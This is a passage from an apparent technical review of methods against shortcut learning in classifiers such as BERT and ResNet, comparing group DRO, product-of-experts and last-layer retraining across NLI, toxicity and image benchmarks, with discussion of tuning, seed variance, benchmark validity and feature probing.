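1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether more than half of the words overlap.
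2. A second language model checks the code, and the system merges duplicates. A pattern stays only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. The system checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is a different one.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

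On MultiNLI, 625 proposed patterns were narrowed to 10. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, on six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Other patterns involved negation and hypotheses much longer than the premise. The pattern most strongly associated with a label was "always" or a similar word in the premise and "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. It failed the last step for both networks, but that test used only 27 edited examples and could easily have missed a real effect. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edits across the two tasks left the correct label unchanged.

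Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified patterns for both families of methods. They combined each pattern with the labels to define groups, cut the groups to equal size, and pooled them. For PoE, they gave the list of true and false values to a small bias-only model. They also tested a PoE variant that weights examples by the inverse frequency of their group.

The main group method in this comparison is last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer on balanced groups. The comparison also includes fine-tuning the whole network on those groups, but not group DRO. SCER combines a worst-group loss with a penalty on shortcut directions in the network's features, but for MultiNLI it used only the negation groups. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, averaged over three runs.

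| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.41 | 74.48 | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | no gain | 71.84 | 72.12 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.84 | 76.73 | 67.03 | 71.78 |
| SCER | 59.59 | 75.29 | 67.06 | 67.57 |
| PoE | 63.84 | 78.01 | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| PoE with group weights | 64.99 | 78.56 | 64.66 | 61.81 |

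On HANS with BERT, PoE with group weights gains 12.58 points over ordinary training, and plain PoE gains 11.43. The 1.15-point difference is well within the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of over 4 points. Unlike Clark and colleagues' PoE network, these networks still accepted more than 97% of the true entailments. However, the baseline was unusually low. Most papers report about 62% for BERT with ordinary training, and the 65% reached here is below the 69.7% that Korakakis and colleagues report for PoE.

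On CivilComments the order reverses, and last-layer retraining beats PoE by 5.9 points with BERT and 7.2 with RoBERTa. With ordinary training, RoBERTa, which has extra pretraining, scores 22 points above BERT on HANS but 3 points below it on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining overcomes word-overlap rules but not the association between identity and toxicity.

They attribute the reversal to the structure of the shortcuts. In MultiNLI, the shortcuts are patterns spread across three labels, and refitting the final layer is too limited a change to correct for them. In CivilComments, they are mostly identity mentions that point towards one label, and the network's features already separate toxic from harmless comments well enough for a new final layer to help. They say PoE does worse there because the bias does not suit a simple bias-only model.

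Other results fit this explanation only partly. Fine-tuning on balanced groups changes every layer, but with BERT it still scores 7 points below PoE on HANS. Korakakis and colleagues also found that last-layer retraining raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 72.3%, above PoE. The choice of groups must therefore matter, as well as the number of layers that training can change.

The ranking of methods on CivilComments also depends on which shortcuts they are given. UNMASK's ten patterns include religious, racial and sexual-orientation terms, as well as insults and frequent use of "you". As a simpler alternative, Ravuru and Srivastava selected the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults. With these words, PoE reached 69.34% and last-layer retraining only about 65%. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK's patterns made PoE more accurate on harmless comments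 and less accurate on toxic ones than simpler lists did. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, which reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more abuse.

It is also uncertain how well last-layer retraining can substitute for group DRO. In Korakakis and colleagues' experiments, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on HANS and CivilComments, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that group DRO usually gave the larger improvement. UNMASK's results therefore do not establish how group DRO would compare with PoE on the same patterns.

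### Why negation-group and HANS scores are not comparable

The best-known results for BERT trained on MultiNLI are Sagawa and colleagues' 77.7% for group DRO and Clark and colleagues' 67.9% for PoE. They differ in more than the shortcut:

| | Group DRO, 77.7% | PoE, 67.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Negation words | Word overlap |
| Test data | Held-out MultiNLI pairs | Pairs generated from templates |
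| Labels | Three | Two |
| Score | Lowest of six group accuracies | Accuracy over all pairs |
| Always answering "entailment" | 0% | 50% |
| Ordinary training | 66.0% (with early stopping) | 62.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues also trained on a smaller split of the data.

Ravuru and Srivastava scored the same BERT networks on both tests, so neither the network nor the training data can explain differences between a method's two scores. SCER had the highest worst-group accuracy on the negation groups, at 73.93%, but scored 5.4 points below PoE with group weights on HANS. Just Train Twice gained 5.8 points on HANS but only 0.4 on the negation groups. Last-layer retraining lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93% but left HANS accuracy about the same. The worst negation group in their test data has 87 examples, so a difference of one or two points there is one or two sentence pairs.

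When Korakakis and colleagues tested both methods on HANS, group DRO scored 2.8 points higher than product-of-experts. Subtracting Clark and colleagues' score from Sagawa and colleagues' would instead give group DRO a lead of almost 10 points.

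## How tuning data and the choice of benchmark change the ranking

Every method in this comparison has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the penalty strength and the stopping point. Researchers usually train several candidates and keep the one that scores best on some dataset, so the result depends on that dataset. Three classifiers from the cow-and-camel problem show how much it can matter:

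| Candidate | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Test set with conflicting examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| PoE, exact bias-only model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PoE, log-odds doubled | 5% | 0% | 100% |

Tuning on in-distribution data selects the first classifier, tuning on validation data with group labels selects the second, and tuning on the test set selects the third, which misclassifies nearly every ordinary photograph.

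### Tuning in the original papers

Sagawa and colleagues tuned with group labels, choosing the penalty strength, stopping point and group adjustment that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. To avoid giving group DRO too many attempts, they tried the six values of the group adjustment at only one penalty strength. Group DRO still had eight combinations of settings on each image dataset, compared with three for ERM, not counting stopping points.

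The balanced validation set for Waterbirds was also unusually helpful for tuning. If its 1,199 images had the training proportions, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one would lower that group's accuracy by about 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with such a validation set, which most applications would have.

Clark and colleagues did not tune plain PoE, so it needed only in-distribution data. They tuned the learned mixin's entropy penalty on the test sets, as earlier work on VQA-CP had done, and acknowledged this as an important caveat. They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one.

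The best-known scores for group DRO, plain PoE and the learned mixin with penalty thus come from three different tuning regimes.

### Random guessing on VQA-CP

Tuning on the test set is especially risky if the test set has a pattern of its own. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes such a pattern in VQA-CP v2. For a given question type, answers that are common in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa.

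They showed that a method can exploit this without looking at the image. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in the training set, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count for that question type. They also tried an ordinary network that always discards its top answer and gives the next one.

A third method, closer to published ones, pairs questions with images from other questions and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high probability on these pairs. A constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the in-distribution test uses 8,000 held-out training questions.

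| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary network, top answer discarded | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| Random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

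Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, but it failed on the other questions because they have too many possible answers.

The last two rows show the effect of tuning for the overall test score. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 12 adds 4.2 points overall, but accuracy falls by 1.8 points on the "other" questions and by 5 points in-distribution. Researchers usually check in-distribution accuracy by retraining the method on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly distributed, and testing it there. This check misses most of the loss. It puts the network with $\lambda = 12$ only 2.7 points below the ordinary one, compared with 10.5 points on the held-out questions.

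The learned mixin may benefit from the same pattern. Its entropy penalty pushes $g(x)$ upwards. When $g(x)$ is too high, the main model learns to subtract more than the shortcut's true contribution, as the PoE classifier with doubled log-odds did. The main model then favours answers that were rare in training, which raises its accuracy on VQA-CP. Compared with Teney and colleagues' ordinary network, the learned mixin with penalty scores 30 points higher on yes/no questions but only 3 points higher on "other" questions.

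Teney and colleagues recommend comparing methods on the "other" questions and measuring in-distribution accuracy on held-out training questions, with the same trained network.

### What group labels are worth in validation

Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens without group labels for validation. They selected each method's settings and stopping point once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies, averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments:

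| Method | Group labels for training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighted classes | no | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweighted groups | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampled groups | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Subsampling replaces group DRO in first place, and Just Train Twice falls below ERM. Group labels also matter more for validation than for training. An ERM model selected using group labels in validation scores about 8 points higher than a group DRO model selected without them.

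The number of settings tried can also change the ranking. On CelebA, the five best settings for group DRO scored between 86.7% and 87.4%, while the five best for ERM ranged from 75.4% to 80.8%. A search over only a few settings is therefore more likely to miss ERM's best result than group DRO's, which makes group DRO look better.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, looked for a selection rule that needs no group labels. They trained over 10,000 models, covering 20 methods (not including PoE) and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

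Rules for deciding when to stop training were tested on six of the datasets. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy two of these rules lose compared with the best possible stopping point.

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
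| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the label where the model does worst, so measuring it requires only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues call its success surprising and suggest that group labels may not be necessary for validation.

The datasets suggest that worst-class accuracy helps mainly when one label is much rarer than the other. This is true of the four datasets with the largest gaps between the rules. A model can get a high average accuracy on them by neglecting the rare label, which worst-class accuracy detects directly. The two rules are nearly equal on MetaShift, a task of telling cats from dogs in photographs, which is the only one of the six datasets that is classified as having a shortcut and no other kind of imbalance. In the cow-and-camel problem, worst-class accuracy would select the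 classifier that relies on the background, because it gets 95% of both animals right in-distribution and the robust classifier gets 90%.

Rare labels also affect how the methods compare. Without group labels, group DRO can only treat each class as a group. This version averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, against 59.9% for ERM. But 60% of that advantage comes from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where group DRO reached 74.7% and ERM 41.7%. Group DRO did worse than ERM on five of the 12 datasets. The highest averages, 66.2% and 66.1%, came from two methods that train the network normally and then retrain only its classifier on balanced data.

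Yang and colleagues also found that the choice of score matters. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

### One hundred runs of the same network

Two training runs with identical data and settings can give very different results on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

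| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS, general overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, unbroken-stretch rule fails | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, grammatical-unit rule fails | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Accuracy varied most between runs, from 4% to 76%, on pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". On pairs that only swap subject and object, one run got none right and another got 66% right. Accuracy on the entailment half of HANS was above 92% in every run, so nearly all the variation was in the half where the shortcut fails.

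In-distribution accuracy is little help in finding a good run, because all 100 runs scored within 1.2 points of each other on MultiNLI. The runs also appear to have learned different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that runs that do well on the general overlap rule and runs that do badly lie in separate basins of the loss. The loss rises along the way if the parameters of a network in one basin are gradually changed to those of a network in the other.

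These figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points for overall HANS accuracy, close to the 3.2 that Xiong and colleagues measured. With a standard deviation of 3 points and five runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 1.9 points. Two identical methods would then often differ by 2 points and occasionally by 4. With that much variation, Group DRO's 2.8-point lead over PoE in Korakakis and colleagues' experiment would not be convincing, although their runs varied less.

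Tuning on the test set makes the problem worse. If a researcher tries ten settings, runs each once and reports the best HANS score, and the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reported score will be 4.6 points too high on average even if the settings have no effect, which is about as large as many of the published gains on HANS.

### Benchmarks that disagree

More runs and fairer tuning would not settle which method is best if the ranking depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, examines this problem using the methods and datasets collected by Yang and colleagues. In the published scores, methods that do better on Waterbirds tend to do worse on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. For example, last-layer retraining is best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++.

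Some of that disagreement may come from noise or from which labels are available. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, last-layer retraining scores highest on both datasets, but its score on NICO++ has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, large enough to change its rank.

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

1. *ERM failure.* A network trained with ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
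2. *Discriminative power.* Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent validity.* The benchmark must rank methods as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third condition requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the shortcut adds to the task:

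$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model is the same network, trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. If the shortcut causes most of the difficulty, reweighting helps the worst group considerably and $K$ is large. On altered versions of Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation or adding noise to the birds raised $K$, while adding noise to the background lowered it.

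They then plotted each benchmark's agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement falls as the difference grows. The table includes two benchmarks they built as checks: Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, which has no usable shortcut.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
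|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
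| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition with changed backgrounds, fails all three conditions. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet only the first two. CelebA meets all three, but Bell and colleagues object to it too, because its binary gender label could reinforce harmful views.

The conclusion about MultiNLI matters for group DRO because its clearest advantage over balancing was on that dataset. Bell and colleagues report almost identical results when they compute $K$ with group DRO instead of reweighting, so poor performance by reweighting is unlikely to be the only reason $K$ is low on MultiNLI.

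A stronger objection is that $K$ depends on the network. Bell and colleagues say that values for BERT and ResNet are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, so MultiNLI's failure is based almost entirely on comparisons with image benchmarks. Waterbirds also passes more easily because the comparison includes a near-copy of it.

They advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that does best there. To test this advice, they treated each of eight image datasets in turn as the new problem. The method chosen this way beat group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, on six of the eight. But the average gain was only 0.3 points, because the method chosen for MetaShift was 3.6 points worse. Group resampling, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks alone,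 gained 0.8 points. These results support discarding invalid benchmarks at least as strongly as they support matching on $K$.

### What a fair comparison would take

Recent papers have adopted some of these recommendations. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists where each method uses group labels, but selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally but does not show how label-free methods perform when no group labels are available. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) compares selection by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, and uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels.

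Comparisons of group DRO and PoE should tune both methods on the same validation data, once with group labels and once with in-distribution data only. PoE could also benefit from the labels, which would help in choosing when to stop training and how strong to make the bias-only model. Neither method should be tuned on the test set.

The tuning budget should include the settings of the bias-only model, and ERM should get as many tuning runs as the other methods. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reruns baselines only where published scores are missing, and gives them the same search budget as its own method. Its other comparisons therefore still combine results from different searches.

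Giving every method the same validation data does not ensure a fair comparison if the data are poor. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies algorithms for learning from many overlapping groups, found that tuning for worst-group loss worked well with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. It recommends tuning for overall loss when data are scarce, but if the data contain a strong shortcut, this would favour models that rely on it. Wrong group labels can also make tuning unreliable. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, an automatic method supplied the labels for one dataset, and validation scores lost any meaningful relation to test scores. Group DRO suffered less than a method with more settings because it needed less tuning.

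The number of runs should depend on the size of the difference being tested. With a standard deviation of 3 points on HANS, having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires about six runs per method, and a difference of 2 points requires about 35. The final runs should use new seeds, as Yang and colleagues' did, so that a lucky run during tuning does not also raise the reported result. To favour stable settings, *SpurCon* (2026), a paper on medical images, takes those with the best average worst-group accuracy and picks the one with the highest average minus standard deviation across seeds.

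Finally, both methods need the same shortcuts and the same tests. For MultiNLI, a single list of patterns could define the groups for group DRO and the inputs of the bias-only model, as in UNMASK. Each trained network would be evaluated on an in-distribution test, the negation-group test and both halves of HANS. Scoring the two halves separately would reveal any network that has merely reversed the shortcut. At 35 runs per method, this would take 70 BERT runs, fewer than McCoy and colleagues trained in 2019.

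## What the trained networks have learned

Benchmark scores measure a network's decisions, so they don't show whether a network that correctly classifies cows on sand has stopped detecting the sand or still detects it but gives it no weight. Most of the evidence suggests that information about the shortcut stays in the network. Group DRO mainly improves how the final layer weights the features, and PoE often leaves the shortcut easier to read from the features than ordinary training does.

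### Refitting only the final layer

The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of numbers, called its features. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Suppose the features of a cow-and-camel network include one number for the background and one for the outline. Refitting the final layer on equal numbers of photographs from all four groups would lower the background's weight from 2.94 to 0 and leave the outline's at 2.20. The earlier layers would not change, so they would still detect the background.

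Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on real networks. Their method, last-layer retraining, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the features of a separate set of examples with known groups, usually the validation set.
3. Keep all examples from the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
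4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty that favours using few of them. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the weights.

The training data need no group labels, and the penalty strength is the only new setting to tune.

The method can work only if ERM learns the core feature. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

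| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the others. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may already have had good features for birds.

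Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a coat or dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a logistic regression on the networks' features could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. With cars and trucks in the bottom half, the regression worked well only if the networks' training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut.

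On the standard benchmarks, last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with the group DRO scores taken from earlier papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Group DRO has a clear lead only on MultiNLI, the dataset where it also had its largest advantage over balancing.

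Refitting the final layer shifts a network from texture towards shape much less than training the whole network does. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the final layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. Training the whole network on such images raises it to 81.4%.

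### Where group DRO's improvement lies

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features that networks learn with ERM, reweighting and group DRO. After training the networks, they refitted every final layer on the same kind of balanced data. If group DRO had learned better features for the core task, it should still have outperformed ERM after the refitting.

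Group DRO's lead over ERM disappeared after refitting. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 90.0%. The pattern was similar on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and a set of satellite images. After refitting, no method that Izmailov and colleagues tested beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset.

Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their final layers were already close to optimal. The exception was the satellite images, where the validation and test images came from later years than the training images, and refitting helped the network adapt to that change.

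These results also help explain why group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty. Many group DRO networks had poor worst-group accuracy at the end of training, but refitting the final layer restored much of the lost accuracy. The networks still had the features for the core task, but their final layers relied too much on the shortcut. Similarly, among ERM networks trained on CelebA with different penalties, the one with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

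Results on Waterbirds are weak evidence about what either method learns, because pretraining supplies most of the features. After refitting, a ResNet-50 that was never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2%, and one that was trained on it reached 92.9%. For a larger network with more extensive pretraining, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. On the other datasets, training improved every network's features, so the close match between ERM and group DRO is more informative there.

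Izmailov and colleagues also fitted final layers to predict the shortcut, rather than the core feature, from the features of networks trained with ERM. On Waterbirds, these layers identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, and training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to read. On CelebA, gender became harder to read from many networks during training, even though ERM networks rely on it for their decisions. How readable a shortcut is and how much the network uses it can therefore change separately.

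### Very small groups and no pretraining

The features may be worse when data are scarce and the network starts from random weights. In the April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested several methods under these conditions. They used five image datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
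| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Has an ovarian follicle started to grow? | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual shortcut value, which left two groups with 8 training images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the shortcut values, so only one group had 8 training images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

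On each version, they trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and then tried to correct that same network with each method. Two of the methods build on techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)* alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
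- *RR-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's features that separates images with and without the shortcut. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to that direction.

The table gives group-balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
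| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
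| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Group DRO beats last-layer retraining in five of the nine rows. Its advantage is larger in worst-group accuracy, where it leads in seven rows and averages 48.4%, compared with 35.8% for last-layer retraining. But it took much longer to train than last-layer retraining, which needed only a few epochs, although no run took more than two hours. RR-ClArC and CFKD each beat group DRO in eight rows.

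The comparison puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the final layer on training images instead of new ones. In most cases they had only 32 such images, and the network already classified them all correctly, so there was almost no loss to reduce. On Follicles they had 372 images, the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and last-layer retraining beat group DRO by 3.5 points. The low scores elsewhere therefore do not show that the networks had not learned the core feature. Group DRO had a similar disadvantage because it also started from a network that fitted nearly all its training data.

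CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Each dataset version had only one starting network, so small differences between methods mean little.

Delzer and Bender also tried to replace the known group labels with automatic ones, which they made by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the other five, the automatic labels lowered group-balanced accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for group DRO and 3.9 points for last-layer retraining.

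### Probing networks after debiasing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's features while the network stays fixed. If a linear probe can predict from BERT's features whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the features contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure, because a probe can memorise examples and may need many of them. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, therefore also measured compression, using a procedure by Voita and Titov. The procedure counts the bits needed to send a list of labels to a receiver who already has the features. Without a probe, sending $n$ labels with $K$ equally likely values takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. With a probe, the sender transmits the first batch uncompressed,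 and both sides train the probe on it. The probe's predictions reduce the number of bits needed for the next batch, and both sides retrain the probe after every batch.

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{\text{bits needed with the probe}}$$

A compression of 4 means that 250 bits are enough to encode 1,000 yes/no labels. Compression is high if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples.

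Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MultiNLI, SNLI and FEVER with ordinary training, PoE, the debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation, using five random seeds for each. They used linear probes to test for two kinds of overlap and for negation words. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property being tested, so a probe could not do well by always giving the same answer.

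The table shows the results for MultiNLI. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT itself on HANS pairs where the general overlap rule fails. In the PoE and focal loss rows, the bias-only model trained at the same time as the main model.

| Training | Bias-only model | Compression, general overlap | Probe accuracy, general overlap | Compression, unbroken stretch | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
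| Pretraining only | none | 1.9 | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | none | 3.2 | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| PoE | Overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 4.2 | 65.3% |
| PoE | Small network | 4.2 | 92.0% | 4.3 | 73.1% |
| Focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 4.4 | 67.4% |
| Focal loss | Small network | 4.9 | 93.0% | 4.7 | 74.0% |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on few examples | 4.6 | 92.3% | 4.3 | 53.2% |

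Ordinary training on MultiNLI makes overlap much easier to extract from the network's representations than it was after pretraining. It was easier still to extract from all eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov tested, including three not shown here, although these models relied on it less in their decisions. The effect grew with a stronger focal loss, as compression rose when $\gamma$ increased from 1 to 4.

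Probes for nine other properties, such as main-verb tense and sentence length, found mostly small differences between ordinary and debiased networks, so the debiased networks did not simply encode everything more clearly.

Results on the other datasets were weaker. On FEVER, compression for negation words was 2.97 with ordinary training and between 3.00 and 3.12 with PoE, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.10. On SNLI, PoE raised compression for general overlap from 4.6 to about 5.0. Confidence regularisation lowered it to 4.2 but raised accuracy on HANS from 48.4% to 62.0%, so a network can become more robust without its shortcut becoming easier to extract.

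Across methods, improvement in robustness correlated positively with compression for six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. For negation on MultiNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models.

### Cues that a good model needs

A robust network may still need information about some spurious features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that help determine it but are not enough on their own. A director's name, for example, is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. In natural language inference, the word "not" helps determine the label, and a model that could not detect it would misread many sentences.

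They make the distinction with two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label $y$ of an example would change if another word replaced the cue:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label after replacing the cue} \ne y \mid \text{cue present, label} = y, \text{context})$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label $y$:

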